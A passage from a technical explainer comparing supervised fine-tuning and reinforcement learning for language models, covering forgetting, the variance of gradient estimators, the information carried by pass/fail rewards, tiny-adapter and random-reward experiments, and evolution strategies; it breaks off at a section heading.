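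They then varied how recently the model had written its training data. When the original model wrote all the answers before training and the researchers kept the correct ones, SFT still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the problems, there was little or no forgetting, and accuracy on the new task matched or exceeded that of ordinary SFT. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar difference when models are trained to reason more briefly. Training on fresh samples shortened the answers without hurting accuracy, while training on a fixed set of the model's own samples shortened them less and lowered accuracy substantially.

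The forgetting caused by training on the original model's own answers is hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. According to its proof, the fully correct distribution closest to a model consists of the model's own correct outputs, in the proportions in which it produces them. SFT on a sample of those outputs should therefore cause very little forgetting.

One possible reason is that repeated training on a finite sample fits the model to those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, probably matters too. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that a rate ten times lower reduced forgetting but also reduced the model's gains on the new task. In their experiments, the link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold.

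### Distillation with the factors separated

SFT and RL differ in many ways at once, so Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, studied distillation, where they could change one factor at a time. They distilled Llama 3.1 8B teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical questions, science questions and Countdown. They varied who wrote the responses (the teacher or the student), the loss (forward or reverse KL over the full vocabulary) and the learning rate (a low rate or one five times higher).

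Whether the teacher or the student wrote the responses made little difference on the trained tasks. The best average accuracy was 73% with the teacher's responses and 72% with the student's. Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. At the low rate, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points, and at the high rate it fell by 11.2–14.0 points, whoever wrote the responses.

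Forward KL gave 71–73% accuracy in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. Reverse KL multiplies the correction for each token by the student's own probability for that token, so the student can hardly learn tokens to which it assigns very low probability. REINFORCE has the same weakness, but here the gradient is calculated exactly.

The learning rate may also explain another supposedly distinctive feature of RL, that it changes only a small share of a model's parameters. In this study, 85–90% of parameters stayed practically unchanged at the low rate and 52–60% at the high one. Who wrote the text again made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the pattern in their own models to rounding, because their 16-bit number format was too coarse to register very small updates. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but no parameters stayed unchanged.

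Nie's small experiment on a 0.6-billion-parameter model also shows how much the settings matter. Mild SFT on grade-school mathematics raised accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no forgetting. Deliberately aggressive SFT instead lowered accuracy to 42.0% and cut a general-knowledge score from 43.6% to 36.4%. A student trained by on-policy distillation from this damaged model beat its teacher on all three of Nie's tests. Nie attributes this to training on the student's own contexts. But the undamaged base model had also beaten the teacher on all three tests, so a student that stayed close to the base model would have beaten it anyway.

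The learning rate can't account for the whole gap in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues tried a range of rates for both methods. A likelier reason for the conflict is that they changed both the source of the training text and the target. Their SFT data had one answer per question, written by DeepSeek R1 or GPT-4o, while the RL reward accepted any correct answer. Piskorz and colleagues kept the same teacher throughout and changed only the source of the text it graded. The teacher also came from the student's model family, so the two models' outputs may have been fairly similar from the start.

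*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) supports this reading with a simple mathematical model of classification. Even when every example is correct, SFT also fits the examples' style, meaning which of several correct outputs they use. This can shift the model's previously learned boundary between right and wrong answers. Exact policy gradients avoid the problem if the model starts with no preference among the correct outputs, because every correct output gets the same reward.

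Piskorz and colleagues observed such a transfer of style when they told a teacher to reason in Spanish. The students switched to Spanish almost completely unless they both wrote their own responses and trained with reverse KL. Students that did both mostly kept answering in English, probably because the teacher still assigned high probability to English continuations after an English beginning.

Training on student-written text helped most clearly on harder problems. Among students trained on Countdown puzzles with three numbers, those trained on their own responses scored 10–15% higher on puzzles with four numbers, whichever loss was used. This advantage did not reliably last through later RL training. After 300 steps of RL on the harder puzzles, the best results came from students that had learned from teacher-written text, although some of those students had scored near 0% before RL.

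## Noise, and where each gradient estimate fails

A gradient estimate can be right on average but too noisy to be of much use, because each training step uses a limited number of samples. The standard measure of this noise is the *variance*, the average squared distance between an estimate and its mean. Averaging N independent estimates divides the variance by N, so an estimate with ten times the variance needs ten times as many samples to be equally accurate.

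### One gradient, estimated two ways

We can compare the pathwise and score-function estimates on a problem where both work. Let x come from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and let its score be x². Egorov (2020) sets this problem as an exercise in *Bayesian Methods in Machine Learning*. The average of x² is μ² + 1, so the true gradient with respect to μ is 2μ.

As before, write x = μ + ε. The pathwise estimate is the slope of the score at the sampled x:

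2x = 2μ + 2ε.

Its average is 2μ. The only random part is 2ε, so the variance is 4 for every μ.

The score-function estimate multiplies x² by the gradient of the log-probability, which is x − μ, or ε:

x²ε = μ²ε + 2με² + ε³.

The odd powers of ε average zero and ε² averages 1, so this estimate also averages 2μ. For the variance, we need the average of its square. Since ε², ε⁴ and ε⁶ average 1, 3 and 15,

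average of (μ + ε)⁴ε² = μ⁴ + 18μ² + 15.

Subtracting the square of the mean, 4μ², leaves a variance of μ⁴ + 14μ² + 15.

Subtracting a baseline from the score reduces this variance. If the baseline is the mean score, μ² + 1, the estimate becomes (2με + ε² − 1)ε, and the same calculation gives a variance of 8μ² + 10.

| μ | True gradient | Pathwise variance | Score-function variance | With mean score as baseline |
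|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 | 4 | 11,415 | 810 |

At μ = 10, it takes about 2,850 score-function samples without a baseline to match the accuracy of one pathwise sample. Two draws, ε = 0.5 and ε = −0.5, show why. They give x = 10.5 and 9.5, with scores of 110.25 and 90.25. The pathwise estimates are 21 and 19, both close to the true gradient of 20. The score-function estimates are +55.1 and −45.1, because each multiplies ε by a score of roughly 100, most of which is the same for both draws. Subtracting the mean score of 101 changes them to +4.6 and +5.4, which at least have the same sign.

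The mean score is a convenient baseline but usually not the best one. Han and Hu give the formula for the best constant baseline, an average that weights each output's reward by the squared norm of its log-probability gradient. In this problem it is μ² + 3, which lowers the variance at μ = 1 from 18 to 14. The difference could matter more for language models, because longer responses have larger gradients and length tends to be correlated with reward. Han and Hu warn that the mean reward may therefore be far from the best baseline.

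### Noise from the rest of the output

Now suppose the output is D independent normal variables, each with its own mean, and the score is the sum of their squares. Every mean is 1, and we estimate the gradient with respect to the first mean only. The true gradient is still 2.

The pathwise estimate doesn't change. Only the first number depends on the first mean, so the chain rule gives zero for all the other terms, and the variance stays at 4.

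The score-function estimate multiplies the first number's ε by the whole score. With D = 100, the other 99 squares add up to 198 on average. None of them depends on the first mean, so they contribute nothing to the estimate's average, but they greatly increase its variance. The variance is 30 + 22(D − 1) + 4(D − 1)² without a baseline and 18 + 6(D − 1) with the mean score as baseline.

| Numbers in the output (D) | Pathwise variance | Score-function variance | With mean score as baseline |
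|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 30 | 18 |
| 10 | 4 | 552 | 72 |
| 100 | 4 | 41,412 | 612 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 4,014,012 | 6,012 |

Mohamed and colleagues describe this growth with the square of D for any score that sums D such terms. They note that we would ideally remove the terms a parameter can't affect before multiplying, but a black box returns the score as a single number. The baseline removes the constant 198 but not the fluctuations around it, so the variance still grows in proportion to D.

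A rollout has the same problem, because the push on each token depends partly on how well the rest of the response happened to turn out. The variance grows more slowly than the square of the length, because a reward between 0 and 1 doesn't get larger as the response gets longer. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for controllers with normally distributed noise and a bounded total score, the variance is at most proportional to the number of time steps times the dimension of the noise.

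Length also makes it harder to correct for outdated samples. Suppose that, for each token, the updated model's probability is either 1.1 or 0.9 times the old one, with equal chance. The ratio for a whole response is the product of the token ratios. For a typical response of 1,000 tokens it is 0.99^500, or about 0.007, but rare responses with huge ratios bring the average up to 1. Han and Hu note that a few samples can then dominate the batch. Training procedures that apply a separate ratio to each token avoid this, but they follow the gradient of a slightly different objective.

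### Steep scores

The pathwise estimate can also be noisy when the score is steep. Mohamed and colleagues cite an upper limit on its variance that depends on the square of the score's steepest slope but not on the number of dimensions. The variance therefore stays low for gently sloping scores, even in high dimensions.

For example, let the score be cos(10x), with x normal as before. The score ripples so quickly that its average hardly depends on μ, and the true gradient is almost exactly zero. But the slope at a sampled x can be anything from −10 to 10, and the pathwise estimate has a variance of 50. The score stays between −1 and 1, and the score-function estimate has a variance of only 0.5. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) plots a similar case, a shallow bowl covered in fine ripples. As the ripples get finer, the variance of the pathwise estimate keeps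 rising, while that of the black-box estimate stays constant.

### Pass-or-fail scores

A step is the extreme case of a steep score. If x scores 1 when it is above 0 and 0 otherwise, the average score is the probability that x is above 0. At μ = 0, this probability is 0.5 and rises with μ at a rate of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

The pathwise estimate misses this completely. The score is flat on both sides of the step, and the chance of drawing x at exactly 0 is zero, so every sample gives an estimate of 0, no matter how many are taken.

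At μ = 0, the score-function estimate is ε when x is above 0 and zero otherwise. Its mean is 0.40, which is the correct gradient. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward changes the estimate to 0.5 × ε for a success, where ε is positive, and −0.5 × ε for a failure, where ε is negative. Both values are positive, so every sample pushes μ up, and the variance falls from 0.34 to 0.09.

Suh and colleagues point out that, in the same example, anyone who chose between the methods by measured variance would choose the pathwise method, which is always wrong here. Its estimates are all identical, so their measured variance is zero.

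Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes the pathwise estimate right on average, but it hardly helps in practice. If the score rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001, about one sample in 2,500 lands on the ramp and gives a slope of 1,000, while the rest give zero. A batch of 100 samples has a 96% chance of containing only zeros, in which case its measured variance is zero even though the true variance is about 400. Suh and colleagues call this *empirical bias* and find it in simulated friction, where programmers often replace an abrupt change of force with a steep ramp.

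An answer checker gives only a pass or a fail, so the pathwise method would not work on it even if we could differentiate through the sampling of tokens. The score-function method needs only some sampled answers to pass and others to fail.

### Chaotic simulators

Differentiable simulators are useful for comparing the two estimates because they provide both a score and its derivative. A simulator computes each state of a robot from the previous one, so the chain rule multiplies together one derivative per time step. If a small disturbance grows by 10% at each step, after 400 steps it is 1.1^400, or about 4 × 10^16, times as large. Systems this sensitive to small disturbances are called *chaotic*.

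Metz and colleagues tested this on Ant, a simulated walking robot. Averaged over the randomness in the robot's actions, the loss changed smoothly with the controller's parameters, but the variance of the pathwise gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. Training the controller by backpropagating through 400 steps failed even after an extensive search for good settings. Truncating the backward pass at intervals let the robot learn to walk, but only within a narrow range of interval lengths, and truncation biases the gradient. PPO, which uses only the score's value, easily beat all their attempts to backpropagate through the simulation.

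A language model's gradient is also a long product of derivatives, yet pretraining works. Metz and colleagues explain that a network's designers can choose an architecture whose derivatives neither explode nor vanish. The designers of a physics simulator have less freedom because they have to reproduce the physics.

Contact between objects can make the pathwise estimate unreliable even without chaos. In one test by Suh and colleagues, a controller had to use one block to push another toward a goal. The pathwise estimate gave better results when the simulator treated contact as a soft spring, but the score-function estimate did better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. In a friction task, pathwise training improved faster at first, then quickly got worse when the object slid off a box, because the gradient did not reflect the drop at the edge.

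Suh and colleagues therefore combine the two estimates. The usual method gives more weight to the estimate with the lower measured variance, so on a pass-or-fail score it would rely entirely on the useless pathwise estimate. Their version also checks whether the two estimates agree, and relies more on the score-function estimate when they don't. In a simulated tennis task, pathwise training produced a controller that missed many balls. Training succeeded with both the score-function estimate and the combined estimate, and was slightly faster with the combined one.

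*Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable simulators, reports that in later experiments by Onoda and colleagues on standard robot-control tasks, reducing variance mattered more than detecting bias. This suggests that hidden cliffs may be a less common problem than ordinary noise, at least on those tasks.

Shu and colleagues also ran small tests on a chain of masses and springs. When the chain bounced repeatedly between two walls, the spread of gradients across slightly different launches grew about seventyfold between 40 and 1,300 steps. With one wall, which the chain hit only once, the spread didn't grow. They caution that this doesn't prove the system is chaotic. In another test, they computed the same gradient with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. After 80 steps, the two losses differed by only about two parts in ten thousand, but the gradients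 pointed in noticeably different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.79.

### When the parameter sets the range

The score-function estimate can also be wrong on average. Mohamed and colleagues give a standard example in which x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and θ, and its score is x. The average score is θ/2, so the true gradient is +1/2.

The probability density is 1/θ throughout the range, so the gradient of its logarithm is −1/θ. The score-function estimate is therefore −x/θ, which is negative for every sample and averages −1/2, whereas the true gradient is +1/2.

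The derivation of the estimate assumed that a small change in θ only makes existing outputs more or less probable. Here, raising θ also makes new outputs possible just above the old maximum, and these have the highest scores. No sample from the old range includes them. Subtracting the mean score, the usual baseline, doesn't fix the problem. It changes the average estimate from −1/2 to 0, because the gradient of the log-probability no longer averages zero.

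The pathwise estimate handles this case easily. We can write x as θu, where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Then x increases with θ at a rate of u, which averages +1/2.

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a language model avoids this failure as long as it samples from its whole vocabulary. Some text-generation software drops the least probable tokens before sampling, which makes the set of possible outputs depend on the parameters. Mohamed and colleagues expect complete failures to be rare in practice. Near-failures, in which a small change in θ makes a very rare output much more probable, are more common and show up as high variance.

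In *A unified view of likelihood ratio and reparameterization gradients*, Parmas and Sugiyama (2021) explain the two estimates as different ways of tracking how probability moves. The score-function method measures how much probability arrives at or leaves each sampled output, so it misses probability that moves to places it never sampled. The pathwise method follows each output as it moves and uses the local slope of the score, which means it misses any abrupt change in the score farther along. They find "no clear winner". The pathwise estimate usually works better when the score is known and smooth, especially in high dimensions, while the score-function estimate works better when the score is steep or pass-or-fail.

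## How much information each kind of feedback carries

A reward of 1 or 0 can distinguish only two cases, no matter how long the response is or how many parameters the network has. This limits what a training procedure can learn from the reward, even if its gradient estimates have no noise. Information theory measures such limits in *bits*.

### Bits in a pass-or-fail reward

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, finding out that an event of probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits, so rare events are more informative. If a model's responses to a problem pass the checker with probability p, a pass gives −log₂ p bits and a failure gives −log₂(1 − p). The average per rollout is the *entropy* of the reward:

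H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Success rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout on average, when the success rate is 50%. At 99%, as at 1%, the average is 0.08 bits, because almost every rollout has the same result and the reward is easy to predict.

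*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) distinguishes the information available in the rewards from the part used in the update. The two can differ a lot in GRPO. When each response has a 1% chance of success, all 8 responses in a group fail 92% of the time. That outcome carries about 0.12 bits of information, but GRPO makes no update from it.

A correct answer carries more information on average than a reward does. When the model gave "fish" a probability of 0.1, the cross-entropy was 2.30, or 3.3 bits in base-2 logarithms. A reward for "fish" also carries 3.3 bits, but the model samples "fish" only one time in ten. The other nine samples carry 0.15 bits each, so the average is 0.47 bits per sample.

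The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on a very simple version of this problem, memorizing a random number between 1 and N. Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward needed far more attempts than supervised learning, as the count predicts. If N is 1,000, the number contains about 10 bits, so ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it above 500?", would be enough to find it. The pass-or-fail reward only shows whether a guess is exactly right. On average, the first guess gives 0.011 bits, and a systematic search takes about 500 guesses. So although this kind of reward can give up to one bit per rollout, it often gives far less during training.

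### Bits in a token of text

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes the best-known comparison with text. Specifying one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits if all are equally likely, which is the most a token can carry. Common tokens are easier to guess, which lowers the figure to about 11 bits. Once a model can use the context, the next token carries only about 3 bits, which Ord takes as typical of most of pretraining.

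As a check, he divides his estimate of the storage in GPT-4's parameters, about 30 trillion bits, by the model's 10 trillion training tokens and again gets 3 bits per token. This agreement is probably a coincidence, because he counts every bit of computer memory that a parameter occupies. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a report by an AI company, cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could store only 0.2 bits per token. The company estimates that typical training text contains around 1 bit of information per token.

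Ord estimates the information per token in reinforcement learning by dividing one bit by the length of a rollout. DeepSeek R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on one mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000, so he takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum length. The reward then provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that a rollout needs about a million tokens, so the reward provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining.

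Ord lists several reasons to be careful with these numbers. They are maximums, and a model may learn much less from either kind of feedback. A reward with more than two values could contain more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since knowing whether the model succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters.

He still thinks the gap has consequences. He hypothesizes that RL makes models much better at the tasks they practice but provides too little information to improve them broadly, the way pretraining did. But practicing on a narrow selection of tasks would produce the same pattern, no matter how many bits each rollout provided.

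The gap alone doesn't mean that RL will reach diminishing returns sooner. A constant disadvantage of 10,000 times would increase the training needed for every improvement by the same factor. Returns would diminish faster only if the information per token kept falling, for example because responses got longer during training.

### A test with small adapters

If RL provides so little information, its effect on a model should fit into a small number of parameters. Thinking Machines tested this with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small addition to it called an adapter. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is

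W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant, B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The *rank* is the width of B. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so an adapter for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Thinking Machines first make the counting argument more precise. A REINFORCE update multiplies the log-probability gradient by the advantage. The gradient depends on the model and the text it wrote, so the procedure could compute it before the grader sees the response. Only the advantage contains new information about what the grader rewards, and multiplying it by the gradient can't add any. The update therefore contains at most as much new information as the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage has two possible values, that is at most one bit, even though the update changes billions of parameters.

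In their main experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with 32 rollouts per problem. The rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to store that information. Training only the adapter reached the same accuracy as training the whole network, both on MATH and on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Adapters of different ranks also matched full training on a larger dataset with Qwen3-8B. But in supervised fine-tuning, low-rank adapters fell behind once the training text exceeded their capacity, and lower ranks fell behind sooner.

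These results fit the count, but they don't confirm that each rollout provides one bit, because an adapter with 3 million parameters would also have been large enough if each rollout had provided several.

A later study, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), seems to contradict them. Yin, Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. It averaged 40.5% with a rank-1 adapter, the same as before training, and 44.9% when they trained all its parameters. They conclude that RL needs some minimum number of trainable parameters.

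Yin and colleagues' learning rates may explain much of this. They never tried a rate above 0.00001, and their comparison used the same rate for adapters as for full training. Thinking Machines searched for the best rate for each and found that adapters need one about ten times higher. In Yin and colleagues' tests, a standard adapter also stayed at 40.5% when they trained it with GRPO instead of DAPO, so low rank was not the only thing that could prevent improvement.

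### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried much smaller updates. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a few random directions of change for each weight matrix in advance. Training determines only how far to move along each direction, and many matrices can share these values, so an update can have as few as one trainable parameter.

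They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K:

| Trained parameters | RL (GRPO) | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The stated accuracy before training is 76%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable parameters.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run went through the problems three times, with four rollouts per problem each time, and produced 90,000 rewards that could have provided up to 90,000 bits. The finished update contains at most 208 of those bits, plus the random directions, which have nothing to do with mathematics. The number of bits in the rewards evidently did not limit this model.

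But the size of the gain is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper lists the untrained model's accuracy on GSM8K as 88.2%, a figure taken from other researchers, and the smaller 3-billion-parameter model's as 76.0%. If 88.2% is the right starting point, RL with 13 parameters gained about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. Different prompts or grading could also explain why the two starting points differ.

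Tiny RL updates also worked in separate runs on harder problems. Training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, training 196 raised it to 53.2%, and full training raised it to 55.2%. The paper doesn't report a supervised comparison for these runs.

The GSM8K comparison also changes the training data as well as the kind of feedback. RL trained the model on its own answers, while supervised fine-tuning used answers from the dataset, whose style may have differed from the model's. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs might change the result.

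In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained teachers by RL, then used on-policy distillation to train students with TinyLoRA adapters. On mathematics, distillation gave rewards 10% higher than direct RL with the same kind of adapter and the same number of steps. Even when each trained parameter was rounded to one of five values, the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy in four subjects. Tiny updates can therefore work with feedback on every token, at least when the student writes the text and its teacher has already learned the task by RL.

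Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and had to change only its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. This fits the finding that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, since Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The paper's experiments were all on mathematics.

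### Why a few bits can be enough

RL fine-tuning can improve a model noticeably within tens or hundreds of steps, which is puzzling if we judge a training method by how many bits of feedback it provides. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained by RL directly from its base model, used 512 rollouts per step. At no more than 1 bit per rollout, ten steps provided at most 5,120 bits. Ten pretraining steps with the largest batches for DeepSeek-V4-Pro provide nearly a billion bits at 1 bit per token, but achieve very little.

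The most likely explanation is that the few bits in a reward concern the task itself. In the pizza problem, the checker's single bit depends only on whether the answer is 48. A written solution might contain 100 bits, but many of them encode choices such as whether to write "so" or "therefore" and which pizzas to count first. A model trained on the text has to learn these choices too, because cross-entropy scores every token.

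Averaging over many rollouts solves the credit assignment problem, and updates to irrelevant wording tend to cancel out. Morris and colleagues describe this as separating signal from noise. Supervised fine-tuning on one solution has no comparable way to separate them.

This also explains why RL depends on pretraining. A few thousand bits can be enough to make a model use a method it already has, but they can't teach it a language. The rewards for all 5.3 million rollouts in R1-Zero's training run would fit in less than a megabyte.

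Cross-entropy can work well on a model's own correct answers. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the better version of rejection sampling, which trains this way, came within a point of GRPO. This suggests that scoring every token is not itself the problem, and that the source of the text probably explains the difference. When the model writes the answers, the average gradient of its log-probability is zero before any selection, so the irrelevant parts of the gradient cancel here too. The new information comes from choosing which answers to keep, and keeping one in eight supplies 3 bits. An answer written by someone else also adds information about that person's wording.

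### Rewards that contain no information

A stricter test of this explanation uses a reward that contains no information about correctness, such as a coin toss for each response. The average REINFORCE step is then zero, for the same reason that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average step.

Some models improve even when rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 test problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the Qwen model's gains mostly disappeared on a newer competition.

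The review describes three competing explanations. One is that PPO-style limits on probability changes favor behaviors the model already has, such as solving problems by writing code. Another is that the Qwen model had seen the test during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The third is that wrong rewards harm stronger models less, because fewer of the responses reinforced by chance are incorrect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the usual test may underestimate the Qwen model before training, because the official chat format lowers its score, so some of the apparent gain may come from adapting to the format.

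In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new arithmetic problems to reduce the risk that the model had memorized the test questions. They ran RL on copies of OLMo-2 7B saved at different points in its training. For the copy saved after 34 billion tokens, true and random rewards each raised average accuracy by less than a point. For the copy saved at the end of pretraining, true rewards raised it by 79.5 points, from 2.5% to 82%, while random rewards raised it by 4.3 points. Nearly all of the improvement with true rewards therefore came from the information in the reward, as the explanation predicts.

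The result changed in *mid-training*, a later stage that uses selected, task-focused text. After the model had trained on 5 billion tokens of this text, random rewards raised average accuracy by 26.8 points, from 13.5% to 40.3%. Four of the eight runs produced most of that gain, ending at 59.0–77.5%. The average change also varied between points in mid-training, with a loss of 11.8 points at worst. Random steps don't cancel exactly, so a run can drift toward a useful habit by chance.

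To separate the effect of the model from that of its data, Mao and colleagues trained the copies from the end of pretraining and the start of mid-training on the same responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. With the other set, they gained 0.6 and 4.5. The starting model therefore affected the result even with the same feedback.

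In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. (Picking out the best of 32 runs by its test score uses up to 5 bits of information about correctness, so a maximum like this one exaggerates what random rewards achieve alone.)

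A large improvement after RL therefore isn't evidence that the rewards supplied much information, or even any. The number of bits available at the start doesn't predict the improvement either. Two OLMo copies both started at 3.5% accuracy, where a reward contains about 0.22 bits, but their best runs with true rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

### What the count leaves out

The number of bits in a text includes surprises that the model can't learn from. Once the model's probabilities for "cat", "dog" and "fish" after "She fed the" match the corpus, the gradients from different examples cancel out, but each new example still contains 1.16 bits on average. Late in pretraining, much of the information per token may be of this kind.

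The figure of 320,000 bits for the MATH run is also an overestimate. Once a response ending in 48 has been marked correct, anyone with a record of the run can predict the reward of every other response to that problem. The rewards for one problem therefore can't provide more information in total than its answer contains. For whole-number answers below 1,000, this is at most 10 bits, so 10,000 such problems provide at most 100,000 bits, however many responses the model writes. Later rewards still improve the model, because a policy gradient update doesn't use the record of earlier ones.

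Strictly speaking, the answer to a mathematics question adds no information. Mao and colleagues point out that it follows from the question, so anyone with unlimited time could work it out. But a model has limited computation, and training can make an answer easier to reach without adding facts about it, an improvement that counting bits doesn't measure.

A reward can carry more information if it gives partial credit. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) trains models to use software tools, with a reward of up to 0.2 for the format of a request, 0.3 for choosing the right tool and 0.5 for the details. If each part were simply right or wrong, the total could take seven values and carry up to 2.8 bits. The total would still be ambiguous, because a score of 0.5 could mean either that only the details were right or that only the format and the tool were.

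Feedback that carries more bits doesn't always help a model learn more. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which GRPO training included a reward of 0.3 for wrong programs that contained a correct intermediate step. The model wrote more of these steps, but its success on complete programs hardly changed. On problems that required two levels of steps, pass@64 rose by 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Each experiment was a single run, and other kinds of partial credit might work better.

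An environment can return information besides the reward. When a programming agent runs its code, it may get an error message that names the faulty line. The standard update doesn't train the model to predict that message. Thinking Machines note that *model-based* RL, which trains a model to predict what it will observe, could learn much more from each rollout, so the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients.

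Even for policy gradients, the proof assumes that the text of a rollout contains no new information about what the grader rewards. This holds when a model answers a mathematics problem and receives its grade at the end. But if an agent can see which of the grader's tests failed and then revise its program, the revised text depends on those tests. The gradient of its log-probability can then contain information about them, so the update can carry more information than the final reward does.

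## Evolution strategies and natural selection as black-box feedback

*Evolution strategies* (ES) try out different versions of a model, whereas RL fine-tuning tries out different outputs from one model. At each step, ES make slightly altered copies of the network, score each copy, and move the parameters toward the alterations that scored well. The copies are called a population, the alterations mutations, and the score fitness. These terms come from biology, but the gradient estimate is the one used in REINFORCE, with a sampled set of parameters in place of a sampled response.

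### Random parameters instead of random outputs

Write F(θ) for the score of a network with parameters θ. The procedure draws ε, a list with one standard normal number per parameter, and scores the copy with parameters θ + σε, where σ sets the size of the alterations. ES tries to raise the average score of such copies:

J(θ) = average of F(θ + σε).

The copy's parameters, θ′ = θ + σε, are a random draw from a normal distribution with mean θ, so we can treat them as the sampled output. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of their probability density is −(θ′ − θ)²/(2σ²), summed over the parameters. Its gradient with respect to θ is (θ′ − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The score-function formula then gives

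∇J = average of F(θ + σε) ε / σ.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the formula this way and use it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. OpenAI's accompanying post of the same title (2017) describes ES as REINFORCE for an agent whose every action is a full set of parameters.

For example, suppose there is a single parameter with F(θ) = −(θ − 3)², θ = 0 and σ = 1, and the two draws are ε = 1 and ε = −1. The copies have parameters 1 and −1 and score −4 and −16. Multiplying each score by its ε gives −4 and +16, which average 6. This is the exact derivative of F at 0, and it moves θ up toward 3. The first copy alone would have moved θ down, even though it scored higher than the second. Subtracting the mean score of −10 as a baseline fixes this, because each copy then gives +6.

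MeZO also uses mirrored pairs like this one, with very small alterations. With larger alterations, ES follows the slope of J, a blurred version of F, which helps where F itself is flat. Suppose a model always outputs its most probable token, which is "cat", and only "fish" earns a reward. A tiny change in θ leaves the output at "cat", so the reward stays the same. But if larger alterations make a few copies output "fish", ES can move θ toward those copies.

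Salimans and colleagues point out that ES avoids the extra noise that long outputs add to REINFORCE, because the log-probability gradient in ES is ε/σ whatever the output's length. But ES changes every parameter at once and gets back only one number. For small mirrored changes, *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) gives the average squared error of the gradient estimate, divided by the squared length of the true gradient, as (d − 1)/n for d parameters and n random directions. With 4 billion parameters and 30 directions, the error is typically over 11,000 times as long as the true gradient.

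### Fine-tuning language models

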